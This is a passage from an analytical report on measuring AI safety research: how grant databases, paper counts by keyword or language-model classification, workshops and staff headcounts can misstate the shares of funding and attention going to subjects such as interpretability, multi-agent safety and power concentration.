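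Some of the remaining government money includes private contributions. The British total includes the Alignment Project, a pooled fund whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, and nobody has published how much each gave. The $20 million from the NSF overlaps with $5 million from Open Philanthropy. But the grant total also excludes the British institute's own budget of about £50 million a year. The records clearly show that governments began funding AI safety in 2023, but they are poor evidence that governments became the main funders.

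### What the largest funder's list leaves out

Coefficient Giving's public database lists 189 grants in 2025 from its main AI fund, worth $324.3 million. The history dataset has fewer than half as many grants for all funders over two decades, and just over half that dollar amount for Coefficient. The dataset's compiler wrote that Coefficient had published no AI total for 2025. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) provided one in September 2026, reporting commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building (training programmes, events and other support for the research community).

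Those two years add up to $519 million. Even counted in full, the government budgets in the dataset total $339 million across all years, or $464 million with two years of the British institute's running costs. So with better coverage of a single philanthropist, the data no longer support the conclusion that governments overtook philanthropy, at least for 2024 and 2025.

Estimates for the same funder in the same year also differ widely. For 2024, the dataset lists about $28 million in technical safety funding from Open Philanthropy, based on the funder's grants database, and also notes the organisation's own figure of about $50 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists $63.6 million for AI safety. Coefficient's later figure of $168 million is higher partly because it includes security and field-building. Comparing $28 million for 2024 with $351 million for 2025 would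 give a twelvefold increase, whereas Coefficient's own figures show that its spending doubled.

The public database has gaps too. As of 1 November 2026 it listed 75 grants from the main AI fund for the year, worth $240.6 million. Yet Coefficient had committed $352 million to its AI safety work in August alone. Manifund found that the database omitted three grants that Coefficient had announced:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research and Coefficient's largest AI safety grant
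- more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research
- $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up

The three missing grants are together worth about as much as all 75 listed grants, so leaving them out can reverse a conclusion about shares. Suppose a neglected subject received $13 million of the $324.3 million listed for 2025, and $12 million of the $240.6 million listed for 2026. Its share appears to have risen from 4% to 5%. If the missing grants contain nothing for the subject, its share actually fell to 2.5%, and the error comes entirely from the incomplete total. Missing grants can also hide a rise, since a single one to a small subject could multiply its share.

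Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that each database includes "the vast majority" of a fund's grants. Grants usually appear within a few months, though Coefficient holds some until the recipient has announced them. Some entries combine several similar grants. In rare cases Coefficient withholds a grant, for instance when publicity could endanger a recipient in a sensitive political or legal environment. If it withholds grants for work on power concentration more often than grants for interpretability, the published records will understate power concentration's share.

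Entries can also change after publication. Over two weeks, the 2025 total for another Coefficient fund, which supports work on several global risks, fell from $97 million to $85 million. Manifund infers that Coefficient changes the dates or categories of existing grants as well as adding new ones. A comparison of two years is therefore more reliable if the data for both are downloaded on the same day, preferably after a year or so to allow for late entries.

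Other funders publish less. The OpenAI Foundation announced in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but it had not listed them by November. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no itemised accounts of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants until it closed in 2026, has a public database that omits about 123 of the fund's 823 grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the fund, reported that 52 recipients in one period, whose grants totalled $1.41 million, had asked to be left out of its public reports. The fund recommended $13 million in grants in that period and paid out $12.16 million, so even a complete list of recommendations would not match the money spent.

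Manifund's *Trace*, a larger database, covered $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants by November 2026, up from $2.8 billion at its launch in August 2026. The increase may include both new grants and older ones that Manifund found after the launch, so it is weak evidence of growth in the field. *Trace* uses rough estimates for funders that don't report their donations, and AI assigns most of its subject labels, which carry a warning that they "may be inaccurate".

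### Assigning a grant to a subject

Even with a complete list of grants, researchers would have to sort them by subject before calculating each subject's share. Candid, an American non-profit, sorts about three million grants a year across all of philanthropy, using a procedure described in its *Grants data fact sheet*. Software searches each description for set phrases, so a grant "for general support" gets a code for general support. A machine-learning model then assigns subjects from the title, the description and the funder's programme area. Staff check some of the largest grants by hand, and they may use a code only if the text contains evidence for it. If the text is too vague, the grant gets the recipient organisation's code.

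Many AI safety grants support an organisation rather than a project, so their titles may not identify a research subject. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $1.557 million to Timaeus under the title "Operating Expenses". A coder could not choose a subject from that title alone, but one who knows that Timaeus studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training would probably choose interpretability.

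Coding grants by recipient works badly when the recipient changes what it does. The dataset treats Redwood Research's funding as money for AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Redwood received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, plus $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund. It had a formal agenda for AI control only by 2023, and its earlier work included interpretability. Applying the later label to these earlier grants explains at least part of why money for AI control appears in the dataset before the papers, as if funders had led and researchers followed.

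Anyone coding grants by topic needs a rule for dividing those that cover several. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* describes $737,000 for research, open course materials and a mentorship programme. A coder could count the whole amount as interpretability funding, or only a third by dividing it equally among the three activities. Candid does not try to divide such grants, because it doesn't know how much the funder meant for each purpose. Larger awards are just as hard to divide. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes money from several funders for both research and field-building.

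The missing $160 million grant has most of these problems. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to others, which an analyst could count twice if the recipients also reported them. The money is for a portfolio of "interacting research areas", and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) mentions that Timaeus has merged with Resolution. An analyst could classify the grant as alignment theory, interpretability or both, and the choice would change each subject's share of Coefficient's 2026 money by many percentage points.

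One grant can also fit two subjects. A project on whether groups of AI agents could secretly serve one person would belong to both multi-agent safety and power concentration. Analysts can handle this overlap by reporting a range, with a minimum that includes only clear cases and a maximum that includes every plausible one. An analyst who sorted SFF's 2025 recipients by cause got $28.2–30.6 million for AI, which is precise enough for most purposes. For a small category, global catastrophic risks other than AI and biology, the range was $30,000 to $292,000. The three subjects here are also small, so their ranges would probably be proportionally wide too.

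Coding grants by subject may also be getting harder. From 2012 to mid-2025, Coefficient published a page with a short summary for most grants, but it has since stopped. An analyst who uses these summaries for 2024 and titles for 2026 will label some 2026 projects "general" or "unclassified" that a summary would have identified, and funding for their subjects will seem to shrink.

The dataset's totals depend heavily on how funding is coded. Evaluations rise from no itemised funding before 2024 to $96.7 million, or 14% of the $680 million that has a research direction. About $66 million of the evaluations total is funding for the Canadian and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office, which the dataset codes entirely as evaluations even though each body has several tasks. Without these bodies, the share for evaluations is 5%.

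### Interpretability's factor of 37

The dataset's best-known comparison concerns money and *attention*, measured by the number of papers that match a set of search terms. It shows interpretability's attention running about 37 times ahead of what its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The calculation is

ratio = *P* / (*k* × *M*),

where *P* is the number of papers on a subject, *M* is the grant money for it, and *k* is the average number of papers per dollar across the field. A ratio of 1 means that a subject has as many papers as its money would predict. For interpretability, *M* is $1.04 million and the ratio is 36.9, so the money that would match its papers is 36.9 × 1.04, or about $38.4 million. The ratio for any other amount is $38.4 million divided by that amount, as long as the field's average stays the same.

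The dataset's total of $1.04 million is far too low. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.64 million over four years for interpretability research by Nora Belrose at EleutherAI, a research group. Its *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) records another $1.1 million for David Bau's laboratory, and its *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records $116,072 for a researcher in the same laboratory. With the $737,000 grant for research and teaching, that makes $4.6 million from one funder. NSF also gave Northeastern University $9 million for a platform that lets academics examine the internal computations of large language models.

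| Money counted as interpretability | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's itemised grants | $1.04 million | 37 |
| The four Open Philanthropy grants | $4.6 million | 8.4 |
| Those four and the NSF platform | $13.6 million | 2.8 |
| The dataset's grants and half of Redwood's 2021–22 money | $14.4 million | 2.7 |
| The dataset's grants and the investment in Goodfire | $51.0 million | 0.75 |

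Adding five publicly announced grants reduces the ratio from 37 to about 3, which removes about 70% of the gap on the logarithmic scale that the dataset uses for this comparison. Without the NSF platform, which could be counted as infrastructure rather than research, the ratio still falls to 8. Reassigning half of Redwood's early money has nearly the same effect as adding all five grants, but involves no new money. The choice of half is arbitrary, since these records don't show how Redwood divided its work.

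The last row does not prove that funding outpaces attention. Some of the investment in Goodfire pays for product development, and other subjects received equity investment too. Including all $268.5 million of equity would change the field's average and bring interpretability's ratio to about 1.

Company spending is the largest unknown. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have produced some of the best-known interpretability research, such as Anthropic's work on tracing a model's internal circuits. Their papers can raise *P*, but the salaries and computing behind them never enter *M*, because companies don't fund their own research through grants. With the five grants included, another $25 million over the whole period would bring the ratio down to 1. A rough tally in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts AI companies' safety spending at $30 million out of a total of $189 million,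 but it doesn't explain the $30 million figure.

Adding company money might not close the gap, however. If companies spent on every subject in proportion to its grants, the field's average would rise by the same proportion and the ratio would not change. Company spending explains the gap only if interpretability depends on companies more than other subjects do. That seems likely compared with governance or agent foundations (mathematical work on idealised agents), but is less clear compared with evaluations, which companies also carry out at scale. University salaries raise the same problem, since professors can write papers without a grant for AI safety.

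These records show that most of the factor of 37 comes from missing or differently coded grants, but they can't show how much comes from company spending. Interpretability may still have less grant money per paper than the average subject, but a factor of 3 would give a funder much less reason to change its priorities than a factor of 37.

### The share that goes to the three subjects

None of these records can be used to calculate the share of funding that went to multi-agent safety, structural risk or power concentration. The history dataset's compiler counted papers on multi-agent safety but gives no grant total for it. Structural risk and power concentration are not among the dataset's directions, but that doesn't mean they received no funding. Grants for them could be under governance, under broad strategic research about global risks, or in the $83.6 million with no specific direction.

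A governance total gives, at best, an upper limit on funding for either subject. The $18.4 million recorded for governance in 2023 could include some work on both subjects, but it also includes other policy work and isn't broken down further. Labels chosen for other purposes don't reliably identify this work either. SFF's 2026 round recommended $31.2 million through what it calls a Freedom Track, but that name alone doesn't show whether any of the recipients study power concentration.

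The total used to calculate a program's share of funding is just as uncertain. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and other funders offered up to $10 million for multi-agent safety. The full $10 million would be 1.3% of the money in the history dataset, 0.3% of the money in Trace, or 1% of what Coefficient expected to commit that year. The funders had announced no winners by November, so none of the money could yet be counted as awarded.

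To calculate a usable share, someone would have to read the descriptions of all grants from a fixed set of funders, classify them under one written rule, and do the same for an earlier year. Two people could probably classify the 189 descriptions from Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025 independently in a week, and their disagreements would show how vague the category boundaries are. The result would cover only one funder's disclosed grants, which is much narrower than all AI safety funding, but it could at least be correct.

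Even then, the share would measure what funders intended rather than what researchers did. Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI is for four years of interpretability research, and the database will still list it under interpretability even if the group spends the last two years on something else.

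## Counting papers and workshops by subject

Publications show what researchers finished, whatever their grants were for. To count them by subject, an analyst can search titles and abstracts for chosen words, or have a person or a language model read each abstract and assign a subject. Both methods first require a definition of AI safety, and the field has grown so fast that the choice of definition can determine whether a subject's share appears to rise or fall.

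### A field that grew elevenfold

The history dataset with the 79 grant entries also counts papers on arXiv, a server where AI researchers post their work, often before peer review. The dataset's compiler combined phrases specific to AI safety in a single search, so a paper that contains several of them is counted only once.

| Year | Safety papers | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | |
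| 2022 | 427 | 22% |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% |

The total for 2025 is 10.9 times the total for 2021, an average growth of 82% a year. For any one subject,

growth in its papers = growth in its share × growth in the field.

A subject with a constant share therefore grew about elevenfold. If it had 2% of the field throughout, it went from 7 papers in 2021 to 76 in 2025. To double its share, it would have needed about 153 papers in 2025. Small early counts are also sensitive to missed papers. If the search missed three of the subject's papers from 2021, its true share that year was 2.8%, and its share has fallen since.

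The number of interpretability papers increased from 69 to 657, a factor of 9.5, which is slightly less than the growth of the field. The compiler's description of interpretability as a rising subject is therefore true of the number of papers, but not of their number relative to the field. Interpretability papers equalled 20% of the safety total in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. These ratios are only approximate shares, because interpretability papers were counted with a separate search and some may be missing from the safety total.

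The number of papers on a subject can even rise because the subject is moving out of AI safety. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, rose from 25 to 1,777 over the same four years. If counted as safety papers, those 1,777 would be nearly half of the safety total. According to the compiler, the method became the standard way to fine-tune commercial models, so most people who write about it no longer think of it as a safety topic.

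### How a search inflates a subject

The compiler also ran separate searches for 23 subjects, which were much less reliable at first. The searches initially matched only exact phrases. The compiler then added synonyms, searched abstracts as well as titles, and chose different arXiv categories for each subject. Every change brought in more papers, and the compiler concedes that much of the apparent growth came from the wider searches. To correct this, the compiler rebuilt all 23 series back to 2015 with one method.

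Many papers also matched more than one search. Activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, is a branch of interpretability, so a paper about it can count under both headings. The compiler warns against adding all the subject counts together, which would count such papers more than once. The single combined search counts each paper only once in the field's total.

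The term "interpretability" caused the most trouble. Researchers throughout machine learning use it, including for models that predict disease, and a search for it caught almost all of that work. The compiler replaced it with narrower terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders", and the count fell severalfold. The search for truthfulness mostly found ordinary language-processing papers about factual errors, so the compiler left those results out of the field's total. Each series now has a noise rating of low, medium or high.

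The search for multi-agent safety papers is vulnerable to the same problem because it includes arXiv's robotics category, where a paper about coordinating warehouse robots could easily match. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) notes that language models have spurred "dramatic growth" in research on AI agents and multi-agent systems in general. A loose search would pick up that growth even if the number of safety papers had stayed the same.

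Using the same search for every year doesn't make the counts comparable when the vocabulary changes. Agent foundations hardly appears in the dataset's paper counts before 2024 because the term is recent, although the work is much older. A search for "gradual disempowerment" would presumably find almost nothing from before the 2025 paper of that title, even if people had already discussed the idea in other words. One check is to ask specialists to list relevant papers from the early years, without showing them the search terms, and see how many the search finds.

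### Counting at conferences

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences by keyword and found about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9% of all papers) and more than 2,000 in 2025 (12%). Most concerned either false information or discrimination and hate speech. Malicious use ranked third and harmful content, such as violent or sexual material, ranked fourth, both with substantially fewer papers. Only 10 of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned harm to users' thinking or mental health, a neglect that Chalkidis and Søgaard wanted to demonstrate.

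Chalkidis and Søgaard's basic list of safety terms includes "safe", "harm", "threat" and "risk". In machine learning, "risk" is also a technical term for a model's expected error. They used more specific terms for some topics to reduce false matches, but there were too many papers to check by hand. They consider the results good enough for general trends, though not for precise numbers.

Language models can use context to distinguish between meanings of a word. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used them to examine whether safety research addresses racial harm. The study covered the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A cheap model first sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning, keeping doubtful cases as candidates for safety or ethics. A second model then judged how central safety was to each of the 3,172 safety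 candidates and assigned a main subject from a list of 19. This left 2,182 safety papers. The annual count rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

The mix of subjects changed a great deal. The paper counts in the table are calculated from the published shares.

| Group of subjects | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
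| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6 papers) | 0.6% (about 8) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (about 770) |

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell by more than two fifths, even though the number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so each accounts for about 3 percentage points, and Silva marks that year's shares as unstable. The fall in agent foundations doesn't depend on the exact starting share, because even a single paper in 2020 would have given it 2.9%, well above its share in 2025.

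Silva links the change to the spread of large language models, which gave researchers chat systems to attack and constrain. If that is right, the background trend moved some subjects' shares by tens of percentage points in five years. An effect of one or two points from a funding call would be hard to detect among changes that large.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar classification of 55,794 papers from three machine-learning conferences. It found 2,328 safety papers between 2019 and 2026. Comparing its results with the keyword counts shows how much the field's measured growth depends on the counting method.

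| Count | Method | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History dataset | Keywords, arXiv | 427 | 3,813 | 8.9 times |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Keywords, conferences | About 600 | More than 2,000 | More than 3 times |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Language model, three conferences | 48 | 744 | 15.5 times |

A neglected subject whose papers increased sixfold over these three years would have gained share if the field grew a little more than threefold, but lost more than half its share if the field grew 15.5-fold. Different definitions of the field explain much of the difference between these two growth figures. Chalkidis and Søgaard include fairness and factual accuracy, which were already large subjects in 2022, whereas the LessWrong classification puts them in separate classes.

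Two studies that both use language models can still classify different papers as safety research. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) filtered papers from twelve conferences with 216 keywords and had a language model check the matches. Silva found 1,882 of their safety papers in the newer dataset, where the first-stage model had classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, and 32% as general machine learning. The labels differ mainly because Roytburg and Miller count robustness and similar work as safety. For ethics papers, the two studies' labels matched 81% of the time.

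Few safety papers in the LessWrong classification are linked to the field's specialised funders. Its compilers checked each paper for a connection to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found one for 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 from 2026 (16%). Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years and the Long-Term Future Fund in 10. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change the overall trend. Most of the growth comes from people outside these organisations, so a funder's grantees could double their output on a subject while that subject's share of all safety papers falls.

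### The three neglected subjects

Conference counts contain some information about multi-agent safety and very little about structural risk or power concentration.

| Subject | Silva | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Chalkidis and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | 19 of 2,182 (0.9%) | 45 of 2,328 (1.9%) | No search terms |
| Structural risk | No category | No category | Socioeconomic risks left out |
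| Power concentration | No category | No category | No search terms |

The two studies' figures for multi-agent safety are 0.9% and 1.9%, although both studies used DeepSeek language models and similar lists of subjects. The LessWrong classification includes papers from 2026, when interest may have been higher, and covers fewer conferences. Using the lower figure as "before" and the higher one as "after" would make the subject's share appear to have doubled.

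Both counts are probably too low because each paper counts toward only one main subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines multi-agent risks broadly, including conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security vulnerabilities. One of the experts called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. A paper about groups of agents that carry out cyberattacks could therefore be counted under red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Silva's model could also label each paper's secondary subject, and including those labels would give a higher count to report alongside the lower one.

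Silva deliberately used a narrow definition of safety that leaves out the systemic risks in the *International AI Safety Report*, so much of the work on structural risk probably falls outside the safety class. The safety categories closest to structural risk are policy and governance, with 21 papers, and strategy and forecasting, with 6. The ethics class includes 194 papers under "Participation & Power", but they cover participatory design, labour, and perspectives from the Global South rather than the seizure of power by a small group.

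Some relevant papers may be listed under technical headings. A study of how to detect an AI system's secret loyalty could count as interpretability, auditing or deception. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) combines systemic risk with interaction between AI agents, so it belongs to both structural risk and multi-agent safety. Adding up the nearest categories could therefore overcount or undercount the papers on these subjects.

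Silva's count covers only selected conferences and excludes journals, workshops, preprints and industry reports. Political scientists and lawyers who study power concentration seldom publish at machine-learning conferences, so a grant programme could double the literature on that subject without changing the count.

Following citations is another way to find papers, including those outside a fixed list of conferences. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers found by a language model. Its compiler collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and the model selected about 3,000 as safety research. The compiler notes that the database underrepresents work that isn't on arXiv, such as blog posts, and is biased towards the original 350 papers. If those 350 include nothing on structural risk, papers that mainly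 cite economists will rarely cite three of them. The method would work better for the three subjects if specialists in each supplied part of the starting list.

### Why small subjects need hand checking

A classifier can miss relevant papers and accept irrelevant ones. If *p* is a subject's true share, *r* the fraction of its papers that the classifier finds, and *e* the fraction of all other papers that it wrongly includes, the measured share is

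*m* = *r* × *p* + *e* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose 1% of papers are about AI safety, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly includes 1% of the other papers. The measured share is 0.9% + 0.99%, or about 1.9%, and more than half of the papers counted are not about safety. If the true share doubles to 2%, the measured share rises only to about 2.8%, an increase of less than half. An analyst can recover the true share with *p* = (*m* − *e*)/(*r* − *e*), where *m* is the measured share, *r* is the fraction of safety papers the classifier finds, and *e* is the fraction of other papers it wrongly includes, but has to estimate *r* and *e* by reading a sample of papers.

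Silva tested the classifications by having a language model from another company repeat them on samples. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions to keep or drop a paper at the first stage. They agreed on 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough, but most candidates pass that test, so they would often agree by chance. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

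κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The two models' agreement score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.46. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of papers. A person then reviewed 131 disagreements and sided with the original classification in 73% of them. This review couldn't catch papers that both models misclassified in the same way.

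These error rates are acceptable for interpretability, which has hundreds of papers, but they could make a count of multi-agent safety papers useless. If the model wrongly assigned 1% of Silva's other safety papers to multi-agent safety, that would add about 22 papers, more than Silva's total of 19. But a small subject also takes little work to check. An analyst could use a broad search to collect a few hundred candidates and have two people read them all.

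*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is a useful model for this kind of reading. One author coded 3,555 safety and ethics papers in random order, seeing only titles and abstracts, with the list of categories reshuffled each time. Each paper could have up to three categories. In a study of funding, coders should also not know each paper's year or funder.

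Counts for the latest year may be incomplete, and a funder evaluating a recent call will depend on them. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists fewer technical safety papers for 2020 than for 2019, and its compilers couldn't tell whether the pandemic, missing records or something else was responsible. The LessWrong classification's figures for 2026 exclude NeurIPS, one of its three conferences, because it had not yet taken place.

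### Testing for relabelling

Any count based on abstracts can rise when researchers relabel their existing work as AI safety. Much research is relevant to safety without being described that way. *Unintentional AI safety research* gives the example of technical researchers who showed that biased training data or badly specified rewards can make models behave in unintended ways. These researchers could add a sentence about AI safety to their next abstract without changing their experiments. A keyword search would then count the paper, and a language model might too if the sentence presents safety as a main aim.

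Silva counts only papers in which safety is a central concern, which excludes those that mention it in passing, but authors decide how to present their aims. Silva also found stronger commitment to safety in safety papers as their number grew. This could mean that researchers came to care more about safety, or that they learned to mention it earlier in their abstracts.

A test for relabelling should compare each new paper with its authors' earlier work and give little weight to the abstract. Roytburg and Miller have part of the machinery. They score each paper by the proportion of its keyword matches that concern safety rather than ethics, then combine the scores of everything an author wrote. An analyst could calculate such scores separately for the years before and after a call. Keywords are what relabelling changes, however, so the comparison also needs evidence that is harder to alter:

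- **Earlier papers.** The analyst collects everything the authors published in, say, the three years before the call. It must include papers outside safety. Only 22% of Roytburg and Miller's 20,690 authors had more than one paper in their dataset, so for most of them it contains no earlier work to compare.
- **Methods.** Readers compare the experiments, data and proofs in the full texts, with the call's vocabulary blacked out. The categories have to be fine enough to show a change. Silva's model recorded methods separately from subjects, but 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, so that label alone says little about whether someone changed direction.
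- **Citations.** The analyst calculates what proportion of a new paper's references its authors had cited before. If they had already cited 30 of its 40 references, the figure is 75%. It means something only beside the usual figure for the same authors, which might be 40% or 80%.

If the abstract shifts towards the funded subject while the methods and references stay the same, relabelling is the most likely explanation. If all three shift, the authors have probably changed subject. Roytburg and Miller caution that citations are a noisy sign of intellectual influence and prefer to study co-authorship. New co-authors who already work on the funded subject would be further evidence of a real change.

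A quicker check is to delete every sentence in the abstract that uses the call's terms and classify the paper again. If a paper leaves the category after losing only a sentence about motivation, it was included because of how it was presented. This check will sometimes wrongly exclude theoretical papers, because the sentence about motivation may be the only one that connects the mathematics with AI.

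The test also needs a comparison subject, because researchers in every field change their abstracts to follow fashion. Suppose 48 new papers on the funded subject have authors with enough earlier work, and in 18 of them, or 37.5%, only the abstract has moved. In an unfunded subject, the same is true of 10 out of 40, or 25%. The difference is 12.5 percentage points, so the best estimate is that about 6 of the 48 papers were relabelled in response to the call. The other 12 of the 18 would probably have been relabelled anyway. The estimate is rough because there are so few papers.

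Some people will fail the test even though they did what the funder wanted. A game theorist who has always studied how firms collude might use the same equations and references to ask whether AI agents would collude. That question is new and may be exactly what the call was for, so two readers should look at the research question in every paper that fails. For people with no earlier papers, an analyst can use their supervisor's record, since a student's first project often continues the supervisor's work.

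### Workshops as an early signal

Workshops can reveal interest in a subject before papers reach the main conferences, because they often accept short or unfinished work and researchers can organise one within months. Counting workshop papers also captures research that Silva's study and the LessWrong classification both leave out. The LessWrong post lists workshops among the places where much safety research appears.

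The number of workshops on a subject is weak evidence that funding has shifted a field, because funders often pay for workshops directly. If a funder pays for four workshops, the count rises by four whether or not anyone's research has changed. A workshop that researchers organise without the funder's help is better evidence of independent interest.

The number of papers at a workshop depends partly on its organisers. They may accept nearly everything in the first year to fill the programme and become selective later, or move to a larger room and accept twice as many. The number of submissions is a better measure of interest, though organisers don't always publish it. A travel grant or a prize can also raise it. At a large conference, a committee decides which workshops take place, so a new workshop may reflect the committee's taste or replace another on a related subject.

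Attendance figures can count the same people repeatedly. Suppose three workshops each have 60 participants, of whom 40 attend all three and 20 attend only that one. Total attendance is 180, but only 100 people took part. If the funder adds a fourth workshop and 60 of the same 100 people come, attendance rises by a third although the community hasn't grown. Projects can also be counted more than once, since the same one may appear as a workshop paper, a preprint and a conference paper. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of their study partly for this reason.

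Public calendars are a poor basis for counting workshops by subject. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* lists the third annual Technical AI Safety Conference, held in Oxford in May 2026. The listing classes the event as a conference but describes it as a one-day workshop, and tags it with alignment, governance and evaluations. An analyst could count it as a workshop on any of these subjects, or not count it as a workshop at all.

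Participant lists and programmes are more informative than a count of workshops, if organisers will share them. An analyst can match names across events to count distinct people, check how many had worked on the subject before, and see how many publish on it in the next two years. The analyst can also check whether a workshop continues after its original funder stops paying.

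## Counting researchers and mapping their agendas

A September 2025 headcount estimated the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical staff doubled from about 300 to 600, while non-technical staff, who work on policy, governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500. If those figures are right, a neglected subject needed 2.75 times as many people in 2025 as in 2022 to keep its share of the field.

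### Counting people through their employers

The headcount's compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The compiler calls the number of FTEs for each organisation "an intuitive guess" based on that information. The count came to 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, of which 620 were still active, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one entry and 40 in the other.

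Readers soon pointed out missing groups and undercounts. One noted the absence of Chinese research groups, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety, and of "responsible AI" initiatives at American universities. The same reader, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, estimated that the center had 18 technical FTEs rather than the 10 listed. Another thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The list also overcounts some groups. It gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a staff member guessed that about a quarter of the work was relevant.

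The largest group missing from the count is probably people who study AI safety outside organisations known for it, such as professors in ordinary computer science departments. These omissions probably distort each subject's share of the total, because some subjects lose a larger proportion of their researchers than others. Economists, lawyers and political scientists who study structural risk mostly work for employers that would not appear on a list of AI safety organisations. Interpretability researchers are easier to find because many work at specialised companies and non-profits.

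### How revising the list changes the growth rate

The 2025 analysis assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it started. It therefore gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, which the compiler agrees is too many. The 2022 analysis instead assumed that organisations grew steadily. For an organisation that started in year *f* and has *N* FTEs in 2025, steady growth from one person gives

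FTEs in year *t* = 1 + (*N* − 1) × (*t* − *f*)/(2025 − *f*).

Anthropic started in 2021 and has 40 FTEs on the list. For 2022, the formula gives it about 11 FTEs, whereas the 2025 analysis gives it 40. The two assumptions produce very different growth rates when each is applied to the whole technical list.

| Basis for the 2022 figure | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate published in 2022 | 300 | 600 | 26% |
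| That estimate without people outside the listed organisations | 220 | 600 | 40% |
| 2025 list, with constant staff since each organisation started | About 405 | 620 | 15% |
| 2025 list, with steady growth from one person | About 160 | 620 | 57% |

The 2022 estimate included about 80 independent researchers and others outside the listed organisations. The 2025 list includes a few individuals but has no equivalent entry, so the published doubling compares two different populations. Between the two analyses, the compiler's long-run growth rate also rose from 14% to 24% a year for technical organisations and fell from 28% to 21% for technical researchers.

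Suppose the number of people working on a neglected subject doubled between 2022 and 2025. The subject's share of the technical field would have risen by about a third if the field grew by 15% a year, but fallen by almost half if it grew by 57% a year. Both results use the same list of organisations and the same staff numbers for 2025.

The fivefold growth in non-technical staff is even less reliable. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the 489 non-technical FTEs on the 2025 list, nearly three times the total published in 2022. If these organisations had as many non-technical staff in 2022 as in 2025, growth would be about 19% a year rather than 71%. Some of them hired many people after 2022, but the compiler also counted their staff more generously. The Leverhulme Centre's estimate rose from about 4 to 25, and a quarter of 25 is only about 6.

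One reader noticed that revisions had consistently raised the historical figures, and suggested that the current count might be 50–100% too low for the same reason. The compiler replied that the newer analysis covered more organisations and used a different staffing assumption. Measuring growth properly would require a consistent rule for including organisations and each one's actual staff count in both years, perhaps from archived team pages.

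### One category per organisation

The headcount assigns all of an organisation's staff to a single category. Interpretability has about 122 FTEs, or 20% of the active technical total, and a third of them are Anthropic's. But Anthropic also works on evaluations and red-teaming, and studies how to shape its models' character. If half of its 40 FTEs work on other subjects, interpretability's share falls to 16%.

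The category "multi-agent alignment" contains 11 FTEs, or 1.8% of the active technical total. Eight are in Vincent Conitzer's research group and three are at Softmax, a company that started in 2025. Adding the five people at Alignment of Complex Systems would raise the share to 2.6%. The compiler classed that group as "interdisciplinary", although it has run experiments on interacting language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that supports research on cooperation between AI systems, is on neither list.

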